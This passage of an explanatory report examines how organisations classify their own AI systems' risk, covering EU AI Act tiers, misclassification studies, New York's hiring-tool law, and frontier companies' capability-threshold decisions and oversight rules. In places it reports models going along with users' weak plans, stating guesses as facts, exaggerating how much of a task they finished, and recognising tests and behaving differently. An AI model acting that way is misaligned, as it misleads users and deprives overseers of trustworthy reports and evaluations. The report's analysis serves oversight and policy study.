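Prior approval would take time and money, much of it spent on harmless products. Interview schedulers and programs that acknowledge applications both fall within the recruitment category, but the Commission's draft exempts them. If each needed a permit, a small company might wait months to sell an interview scheduler. The authorities would also need enough trained staff to issue the permits, and many EU countries have struggled even to set up an authority.

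Providers also know things that officials would have to find out. The company behind *Siftwell* knows what data its score uses and what it plans to change next month. It can reconsider its classification with every update, while an official's approval describes the product as it was on the day of the review. And because the company makes the decision, it remains responsible for the classification and can't answer a complaint by pointing to a government certificate.

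Volume is a weaker reason for self-classification in AI than in games. IARC handles hundreds of thousands of ratings a year, mostly for games that few people will play. The AI Act's high-risk list covers a limited set of uses, and only some providers will claim an exemption. Officials could perhaps read all of those claims, even if they couldn't test every system. No one will know how many claims there are until providers register them.

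### The case against

The most obvious objection is that providers benefit from deciding their systems aren't high-risk. They avoid the requirements, and so do their customers, who may prefer a product that comes with fewer duties. A provider that wrongly chooses the high-risk tier bears the burden itself, but if it wrongly claims an exemption for a hiring system, much of the harm falls on job applicants.

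Those applicants would also struggle to notice a wrong exemption. Under the AI Act, employers must tell people when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, and people can ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them. A wrong exemption removes both rights. Someone whom *Siftwell* ranked 150th might never learn that the system exists, so could hardly complain about its classification. Data protection law still applies and may entitle the applicant to some information, but it doesn't require the employer to say which risk tier the provider chose.

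A provider that knows its product well may still misclassify it, because the exemption depends on whether the system materially influences decisions, and that depends partly on customers. One recruiter may read all 300 CVs and ignore the system's scores, while another may read only the ten ranked highest. The provider may not know which is typical. It may also know much less about the law than an official who has read a hundred similar claims.

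These objections are stronger for some systems than for others. It is easy to check whether *Siftwell* produces a score, because anyone with access to the product can see it on the screen. An authority could settle that case in an afternoon, much as Xiao could find a loot box within an hour. It is much harder to judge a tool whose influence depends on the order of its search results or on how busy the recruiters are. A second opinion before launch would be most useful for systems like that, but the EU's procedure doesn't provide one.

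## Do organisations put their AI systems in the right tier?

Nobody knows how often organisations put their AI systems in the wrong tier. The EU's high-risk rules for listed uses don't apply until December 2027, so there is no record of whether providers comply. Researchers have instead asked people to classify sample systems, and auditors have looked at governments and employers. They found that informed people often disagree about a system's tier and that many organisations never assess their systems. There is much less evidence that organisations skew assessments in their own favour.

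A wrong tier doesn't show which of these failures caused it. The maker of *Siftwell*, the invented tool that scores job applicants, might call it low-risk because its lawyers found the criteria confusing, because nobody there had read them, or because the lawyers saw the problem and the sales team overruled them.

### Systems that are hard to place

The German initiative appliedAI, which promotes AI in industry, tried to classify 106 business systems under drafts of the AI Act. It took them from a public library of examples in ten business functions, such as marketing and human resources. According to appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), 19 were high-risk (18%), 44 were low-risk (42%) and one was possibly prohibited. The other 42 (40%) were unclear, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been between 18% and 58%.

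Systems were much easier to classify in some business functions than in others. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, and 13 of the 14 in marketing and sales were low-risk. In accounting and finance, seven of the ten were unclear.

Much of the doubt came from undefined terms. The draft covered AI that allocates tasks to workers, but it didn't define "task" or distinguish allocating a task from recommending one. It also covered safety components, which left appliedAI unsure about software that predicts when a machine will break down, because such software often isn't part of the machine.

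The 40% figure probably overstates how often a provider would be unable to classify its own system. The classifiers worked from short descriptions of systems that other people had built, whereas a provider could answer some of the open questions by asking its engineers. The law has also changed. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the 2023 analysis did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption, which may resolve some of the earlier uncertainty but has also created more.

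appliedAI assumed that companies in doubt would choose the high-risk tier to be safe. If so, most errors would be over-ratings, as they were among Australian game developers. But it had also heard from vendors that customers avoided AI that might turn out to be high-risk, which gives a vendor a good reason to choose the lower tier.

### A quarter of German startups

The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) applied the final Act to a larger sample. Researchers collected 2,451 uses of AI from the websites of 628 German startups and gave each startup the tier of its riskiest use. They could not place 69 startups (11%), often because the tier depended on details missing from the website. For example, software that plans staff shifts may be low-risk if it uses predicted customer numbers but high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual employees.

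The institute classified 142 of the 559 startups it could place in a risk tier (25.4%) as high-risk. It concluded that the European Commission's estimate of 5% to 15% was too low for German startups. But the Commission was estimating the share of AI applications, whereas the institute counted a startup as high-risk if any of its uses was.

The startups had about four uses each. If 7% of uses were high-risk and spread at random, about 25% of startups (1 − 0.93⁴) would have at least one. High-risk uses probably cluster in certain startups, which would put the true share of uses above 7%, but the result doesn't contradict the Commission. The researchers also ignored the Article 6(3) exemption, and applying it would lower the share. An authority that expected a quarter of all systems to be high-risk could therefore suspect honest providers.

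Five language models voted on the tier for each use, and two people then checked the result. The models' tier matched the final one for 501 of the 559 startups, or 89.6%. This may overstate the models' accuracy, because the reviewers saw the models' answer before giving their own and may have deferred to it. The figure also leaves out the 69 startups that nobody could place, which were presumably the hardest.

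In 55 of the 58 disagreements, the models rated the startup high-risk and the reviewers rated it lower. The models missed none of the startups that the reviewers considered high-risk, but reviewers could have found a miss only by overruling a model's lower rating. The five models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Do people agree about the same system?

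In *Tough Decisions?* (2023), Hanif, Constantino and colleagues asked 16 people, seven of them with a legal background, to assign each of eight short case descriptions to one of the draft Act's four risk levels. Each participant classified four cases unaided and four with a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to an answer.

Four of the cases, including a spam filter, a chatbot and a system that recognises patients' emotions, were supposed to be obvious because the draft itself dealt with them. Unaided participants chose the right level for only 65.6% of these (21 of 32 answers), and those with a legal background for 71.4%. The decision tree raised the overall figure to 71.9% (23 of 32), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

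The other four cases, such as a system that detects a lorry driver's tiredness and plays a sound to keep the driver going, were harder and had no authoritative answer. The researchers therefore used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how far people agreed. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| | Obvious cases | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.32 | 0.23 |
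| With the decision tree | 0.44 | 0.09 |

Agreement was poor throughout, and the decision tree seems to have made it worse on the harder cases. Each step of a decision tree requires a definite yes or no, so two people who disagree about one vague word can end up on different branches. But there were so few participants that this result could also be due to chance.

The experiment was harder than real life in some ways. *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants received the relevant articles in advance but spent less than two minutes on each case on average. A company's lawyers would take longer and could ask what the product does, but they would also be working for a client who preferred a particular classification.

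In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) asked five AI ethics experts about the risk level of two open-source systems. All five said that a CV-ranking tool similar to *Siftwell* was high-risk. They disagreed about a medical imaging tool that also predicts body statistics from scans. Three called it high-risk, one thought it was prohibited, and one could not tell.

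The researchers had chosen the imaging tool because the fact that decided its tier was disputable, so the split doesn't indicate how often experts disagree in general. It does show how far apart they can be, since a provider can sell a high-risk system but not a prohibited one. Missing information may have contributed to the split, as the researchers' software searched each system's documents for 44 facts relevant to classification and found only about six.

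### Staff who classify their own company's systems

Employees should know more about their company's products than outside experts do. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff used an online questionnaire to apply the final Act. Observers watched 11 of them classify real projects, and the other 67 worked alone.

Several of the employees observed misread the question about prohibited practices. They considered how someone might misuse the system instead of what the company intended it for, so they often chose the wrong tier. This mistake makes a system look more dangerous than it is.

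Other mistakes could put a system in either too high or too low a tier. The AI Act and EU machinery law define "safety component" differently, so an engineer who has used the machinery definition for years might apply it to the AI Act without noticing. Employees also had to understand up to 20 other EU laws to know whether a product needs an outside safety check. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 had trouble with particular questions, and nine of them mentioned the one about outside safety checks.

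Only six of the 67 employees clicked for an expert's contact details, although the group rated access to an expert as very helpful. Some of the rest surely didn't need one, but others may not have sought help because they didn't realise they had misread a question. South Korea's optional confirmation has the same weakness. Schnitzer and colleagues did not report how many of the employees' final answers were right, so their results explain how errors happen but not how common they are.

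### Governments that never made the assessment

Many public bodies in the Netherlands had not tried to apply risk criteria, so unclear criteria could not have misled them. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covers 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. For more than half of these systems, the organisations had not weighed the risks against the benefits.

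Dutch central government organisations classified most of their AI systems as minimal risk. Many of these ratings may be right, since about two thirds of the systems mainly supported internal work, such as turning speech into text. But some were little more than guesses. van Noordt (2024), in slides on the audit, quotes one organisation that had sorted its systems only roughly and said of the actual classification, "we expect we'll have to reclassify some systems". Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, the full Dutch report, states that no organisation reported using a prohibited system, but a few weren't sure.

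The organisations had also skipped the risk assessment for a third of the systems they themselves called high-risk, according to a passage that senators quoted in the Dutch Parliament's papers. Disorganisation explains this better than self-interest, since an organisation trying to hide a dangerous system would be unlikely to label it high-risk. The government also had no standard assessment tool. It told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that several tools existed, including one for human rights, but organisations were choosing among them or inventing their own.

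The Court of Audit also concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. That is plausible, but the published ratings are the organisations' own, with no independent ratings for comparison, so they can't show whether any organisation acted on the incentive. The audit came out in October 2024, before any of the AI Act's high-risk duties applied, so a missing assessment did not breach the Act.

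### Written reasons and fixed formulas

The US federal government makes its agencies justify some low classifications. Under April 2025 rules from the Office of Management and Budget, an AI system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The rules list uses that are presumed high-impact, including screening applicants for federal jobs. An agency can decide that a listed system isn't high-impact, but it has to document why.

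Agencies also publish inventories of their AI systems, in which they can mark a system as presumed high-impact but judged not to be. Outsiders can therefore count how often agencies reject the presumption, but the count would include both correct and mistaken rejections. An agency is probably right to reject the presumption for a chatbot that tells benefit claimants the office's opening hours, and probably wrong to reject it for software that ranks their claims. To find the error rate, somebody independent would have to read the agencies' reasons and examine the systems.

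An inventory also can't help with a system left out of it. New York City, for example, relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to a City & State (2026) article on a state audit of the city.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is closer to the IARC questionnaire. A federal department answers set questions about an automated decision system and its safeguards, and a formula converts the answers into one of four impact levels. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, the formula takes 15% off the system's risk score.

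Level III begins just above 50% of the maximum risk score, so that discount moves a system that scores 55% down to Level II if the department reports strong safeguards. Level II systems may decide alone, so a department that is too optimistic about its smaller safeguards could lose the most important one, Level III's requirement that a human make the final decision.

Canada requires departments to publish the results, which lets outsiders look for implausible answers but doesn't confirm that the answers are true.

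### Employers who decide that the law doesn't apply

In New York City, employers decide whether Local Law 144 covers the hiring tools they use. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires an independent audit of each covered tool for race and sex bias. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tool.

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Under the rules reproduced with it, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions.

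Suppose an employer combines *Siftwell*'s score with an interview. The law applies if the score counts for 60% and the interview for 40%, but if each counts for half, the employer can argue that it doesn't. However, the weights don't measure the score's effect on applicants who never got an interview because their score was low. An employer that decides it is outside the law doesn't have to report that decision to anyone.

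For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13. Employers with no report on record may still have complied with the law, and Wright and colleagues rightly don't count them all as violators. Some may not have used such tools at all, while others may have used them in ways the law doesn't cover or published an audit where the students couldn't find it. Neither the students nor a job applicant could tell these employers from the ones breaking the law.

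Later evidence suggests that at least some of the missing audits were violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city enforces the law. The city had found one potential violation, but the Comptroller's team examined 32 companies and found 17 that the city had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

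The 17 violations can't be read as a violation rate of 17 in 32, because they were only potential violations and one company can account for several. The large gap between 17 and one could mean that the city's officials were careless or that the two teams read the law differently. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller blamed the city and called its enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews.

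The city had the most trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a press release reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Complaints are unlikely to reveal these cases, since applicants may not know about the software. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

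### Do organisations favour themselves?

The audits that New York employers did publish give the best hint of self-serving decisions. Most report an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found had ratios above 0.8.

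One explanation is that employers with bad results didn't publish them. Suppose 40 employers commission audits and half get a ratio below 0.8. If those 20 then decide that their tools play only a minor part in hiring, and so fall outside the law, the public will see only the 20 audits with good results. The definition is vague enough that each employer might be able to defend this decision, even if it was made out of self-interest.

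There are more innocent explanations. The tools may have been fair, or employers may have stopped using the ones that failed, which is what the law's supporters would want. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an auditor can also leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, as long as the audit discloses the choice, so an employer could get a better ratio from the same tool without hiding anything.

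To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to see employers' unpublished audits and find out when each employer decided the law didn't apply. If employers were much more likely to decide this after seeing poor results than after seeing good ones, confusion about the definition would be a weak excuse.

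## How do frontier AI companies decide how dangerous their models are?

The leaders of a frontier AI company decide whether its model has reached a capability threshold, and test scores often don't settle the question. In September 2026, Anthropic decided that its Mythos 5.1 model could not replace a world-leading weapons specialist, although the model had passed the main benchmarks on the automated tests for that danger. It based this decision on experts' accounts of the model's mistakes. The EU and California now make companies report parts of this process, but neither requires an outsider to confirm the result before release.

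### From threshold to system card

A company starts by setting its capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical level for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, and in April the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas.

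The company then tests the model, often at several points during training. Some tests use a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal could look like a lack of ability. Staff compare the results with the threshold and make the case for a decision. If the model has reached the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and stronger security against theft of the model. It publishes the system card when it releases the model.

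Insiders make the decision at all three companies. At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a decision, senior management decides, and the board can reverse the decision. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must approve a written safety case before the company can release a model widely, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies. Google DeepMind promises to involve outsiders "where required or appropriate", which leaves much of that choice to the company. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework's governance section as thin.

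Anthropic's 2024 policy gave the final say to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the company applies the policy. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also has rules for choosing outside reviewers of the company's risk reports. These reports cover all of Anthropic's models together, while a system card covers each new release.

### Anthropic's lower biology threshold

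Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic applied these thresholds to three new models in autumn 2026: Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It sells each Mythos model to the general public under the name Fable, with stricter safeguards. It decided that none of the three had reached CB-2. The Mythos 5.1 decision is the best one to follow in detail because Anthropic relied on it again three weeks later for Opus 5.5.

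Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports the model's benchmark results. The benchmarks mark what the company calls notable capability, so passing one does not mean that the model has reached the threshold.

| Threshold | Test | Benchmark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Two long planning tasks in virology | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| CB-1 | Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
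| CB-1 | Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' safety screening | Full marks on all 10 viruses | Full marks on 1 |
| CB-2 | Predicting and designing the behaviour of RNA sequences | Better than 75% of 57 skilled people | Passed |
| CB-2 | Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a standard AI tool for proteins | Passed |

The model passed two of the three CB-1 tests, one of them narrowly. Anthropic doubts the test the model failed and plans to drop it, because its automatic grading can reject a design that might work and accept one that wouldn't.

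These scores don't prove that the model could help a science graduate build a weapon. A written plan for obtaining a virus doesn't show that someone could carry it out, and nobody can ethically run the full experiment. Anthropic therefore concluded in the detailed section that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" CB-1, and said it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having crossed it. Anthropic is less careful in the summary at the front, where it states that the model has CB-1 capabilities.

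### What "cannot rule out" means

Anthropic took the same approach in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons, so it released the model under stricter safeguards. A company that says it "cannot rule out" a danger means that its tests can no longer show the model is safe, not that they have shown it is dangerous.

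The phrase also sets the burden of proof. If tests leave a 30% chance that a model is above the threshold, a company that adds safeguards unless it can rule out the danger will add them, while a company that adds them only when the danger is more likely than not will leave them off.

Which approach is better depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the chance that the model is above the threshold, M the harm from missing a dangerous model, and S the cost of putting safeguards on a harmless one. Safeguards are worth having when

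pM > (1 − p)S, or p > S ÷ (S + M).

If failing to restrict a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, a company should restrict any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. By this reasoning, Anthropic was right to treat its models as CB-1 without waiting for proof.

Assigning a model a higher risk level as a precaution is like a game developer overstating the amount of blood in a game to be safe. But if the caution is unnecessary, it mainly hurts biologists whose legitimate questions the filters block. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85%. The company still barred work such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or weapons. The risk category alone therefore doesn't determine how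 strict the safeguards are, because the developer also sets their strictness and can change it later.

### The higher threshold

Anthropic was less cautious about the burden of proof in its CB-2 decision. Mythos 5.1 passed the first benchmark on the RNA test, and one of its eight attempts at the prediction part beat the best of the 57 people. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the top performers in the US labour market at this kind of task. But the company considers such skills necessary, not sufficient, for CB-2, because a weapons programme involves far more than a two-hour data analysis exercise.

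Anthropic therefore had experts in biology and chemistry work through attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

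Three qualified chemists gave the same model ratings that spanned almost the whole scale, so a small panel's result depends heavily on whom the company invites. Each rating also reflects what one person managed to get out of the model, and another user might have asked better questions.

Another exercise matched the wording of CB-2 more closely. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an invented fungus. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

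Anthropic accepted that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, which is uncomfortably close to replacing scarce experts, at least for planning a defence on paper. It still judged that the specialists had a modest edge, because they spotted technical problems the model had missed. Five teams are too few to show whether that edge was real.

Anthropic decided that the model did not qualify as CB-2 because of weaknesses that reviewers found. The model rarely had new ideas and kept returning to the same design. It went along with users' weak plans, sometimes misreported earlier research findings, and presented guesses as firm figures. These weaknesses are sensible things to look for, since a world-leading expert would have few of them, but none had a numerical threshold that would have changed the decision.

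The reviewers also worked mostly with an earlier helpful-only version, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version than in the finished model. Since the weaknesses were the reason for keeping the model below CB-2, any exaggeration of them would favour the lower category. Anthropic acknowledged that this modestly reduced its confidence, but said it had readily observed similar weaknesses in the finished model.

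Anthropic hedged by giving Mythos 5.1 wider biology safeguards than weaker models such as Opus 5, without calling it CB-2. This is a reasonable compromise that makes the label matter less. But by the earlier calculation, when an ability is more dangerous, a company should act on a smaller chance that the model has it. Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 because it couldn't confidently rule that out, yet decided the model was not CB-2 despite holding that view "with some uncertainty".

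MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed the public evidence for the decision and called for independent risk assessments. It pointed out that much of the evidence depended on tests run with people. These tests are slow and expensive, so a company that releases a model every few weeks will be tempted to reuse old conclusions.

### The next two models

Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as CB-1 rather than CB-2, as it had Mythos 5.1, based partly on a comparison of the two models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 out of CB-2.

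Comparing each new model with the previous one saves work, but small increases in capability can add up until a model crosses a risk threshold without anyone noticing. If each model is 5% more capable than the last, the tenth is about 55% more capable than the first (1.05⁹ ≈ 1.55).

The exercise for Mythos 5.2 showed a larger change, according to system card results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again found that the model had poor judgement about which ideas were new or important.

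Mowshowitz, a commentator who regularly reviews these documents, agreed that the model was below CB-2. But he objected that Anthropic hadn't explained what higher number would have put it over that threshold, and he doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. The first objection is hard to answer, because nobody outside Anthropic can work out whether 30 working days, or a feasibility score of 6, would lead to CB-2. A game developer, by contrast, can look up which answer leads to an M rating.

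### When the company rewrites the threshold

Anthropic had also reworded its CB-2 threshold by late May 2026. The old wording was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, and the new one is about whether the model can replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called this a clarification. However, a model that greatly speeds up a competent team but can't replace a world-leading specialist could arguably meet the old threshold and not the new one.

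The company released Mythos 5 about two weeks after rewording the threshold, and found the CB-2 decision much less clear than it had been for earlier models. The timing doesn't show that the company changed the threshold so that the model would fall below it. Thresholds written before anyone has seen a capable model are bound to need revision, and the new wording is easier to apply. But the company chose that wording itself, and it benefits when its models are placed in a lower category.

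Other revisions have gone further. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped its commitment not to release any model with more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). In February 2026, it replaced that approach with one that relies less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary.

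Such freedom is normal in the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. All 12 explain how the company can update its policy, but only eight set conditions for halting development.

### When staff are the test

Anthropic relies even more on its own staff when it judges whether AI could take over AI research. A model reaches the threshold for this if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress, which the company takes to mean a sustained doubling of the pace.

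Models now beat the best human scores on many of the automated tests for this ability, so Anthropic didn't run those tests on Mythos 5.1. The most important evidence was the judgement of staff who had used the model in their daily work. They didn't think it was close to replacing them, especially the senior ones, and had seen it state guesses as facts and exaggerate how much of a task it had finished. Staff know the work better than any outsider, but they are judging their employer's product and whether it could replace them, and either could bias their answers.

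Anthropic used internal measures to judge the pace of progress, but it removed many of them from the public version of its risk report, so readers can see its conclusion but can't check it. The measures matter because Anthropic may be close to the threshold. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. He thinks the company should have treated the threshold as crossed.

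METR also tested Opus 5.5 before its release, using five tasks over 10 business days. METR wrote the summary for the system card, and Anthropic could review and edit that summary before METR approved the final text. METR (2026) states that the work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies.

### What the EU requires

Companies wrote their own frameworks first, and lawmakers built on them. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a number the provider can calculate.

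A common estimate of that number is six times the model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) times the pieces of text it learned from. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion pieces of text, the estimate is

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵,

which is above the line. With half as many parameters, the model would fall just below it.

The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The maker of a frontier model therefore has to ask for an exemption, whereas the maker of *Siftwell*, the invented hiring tool, can exempt itself from the high-risk tier.

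A provider in this tier must test its model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. These duties began in August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, but providers don't need its approval before releasing one.

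The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice details how companies can comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means. Signatories, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, normally by the time of release. Each report must explain why the company considers the model's remaining risk acceptable.

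The code also requires signatories to have independent outsiders test their models. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for a qualified tester and found none. The company decides what the results mean even when outsiders do the testing.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and disclose how far outsiders took part in it, though the law doesn't require them to involve outsiders.

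Developers send some information to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead of the public. They give the office summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they report the incident to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable, and it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a company can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI now has a separate document explaining how its practices meet the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026), and Anthropic has one too.

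New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach, but developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Who receives the reports | Mandatory outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | European Commission and its AI Office | None before release, though the AI Office can test models |
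| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary | AI Office | Outside testing, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | The public and the new state office | None |

The penalties differ more than the duties. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered by the main duties and far less for the largest. New York will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's maximum is 3% of annual revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

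## How accurate are frontier companies' reports about their own models?

Nobody knows how often frontier companies put their models in the wrong risk category, because independent judgements to compare with theirs are rare. The partial evidence suggests that their conclusions are sounder than the arguments they publish for them. In three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, outsiders agreed with the company about the overall level of risk but found serious gaps in its argument for that conclusion. Even an honest report can be wrong, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave differently as a result.

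### Why there is no error rate

An Australian official could check a game's rating by playing it. There is no equally direct way to check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and waiting to see whether a catastrophe occurs is a poor substitute. Suppose a company rates its model's risk as negligible when the model adds a 2% chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of getting through ten years without one is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so a decade of waiting probably wouldn't reveal the error.

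Government testers come closest to acting as a ratings board. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes trends across those systems, so readers can't use it to check whether a particular company classified a particular model correctly.

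Outside testers also have limited access. Until recently, they often got only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst dangers may arise earlier, while a company is using an unreleased model internally. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded testing itself, but a test of the final version can't reveal what an earlier version did.

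Some outside assessments also rely heavily on information from the developer. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed the model's research abilities based mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own. Anthropic then wrote in the system card that METR's external testing had "produced findings consistent with this assessment". That is true, but it is much weaker support than it sounds, because misleading scores from Anthropic could have skewed METR's findings in the same direction.

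### The maths score that shrank

Ordinary benchmark scores are easier to check than danger, and in one well-known case a company reported a higher score than an independent tester found. In December 2024, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, announced that a new model, o3, could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. Every other available model solved less than 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch AI, the research institute that runs FrontierMath, tested it. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reported a score of about 10%.

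Bad luck can't explain a difference that large. On a test of 300 questions, a model that solves 10% on average will usually score within about 3.4 percentage points of that.

The two scores most likely describe different systems. Chen had said that the result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model do much more computing before it answers. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* calls his figure a likely upper bound, from a version that used more computing power than the one OpenAI sold. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have used a better scaffold, the software around a model that helps it work through a problem, and noted that its own test used a newer set of questions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had early access to o3, confirmed that the released model was not the one in the demonstration, according to Hashnode Hub's *OpenAI’s o3 Model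 Underperforms in Independent Math Benchmark, Raising Transparency Concerns*.

Chen's 25% figure was therefore probably accurate for a system that customers couldn't buy. A customer who remembered only that figure would have been disappointed with o3, especially since the smaller o3-mini also ranked above it in Epoch's updated results, according to Crouse in *OpenAI's o3*.

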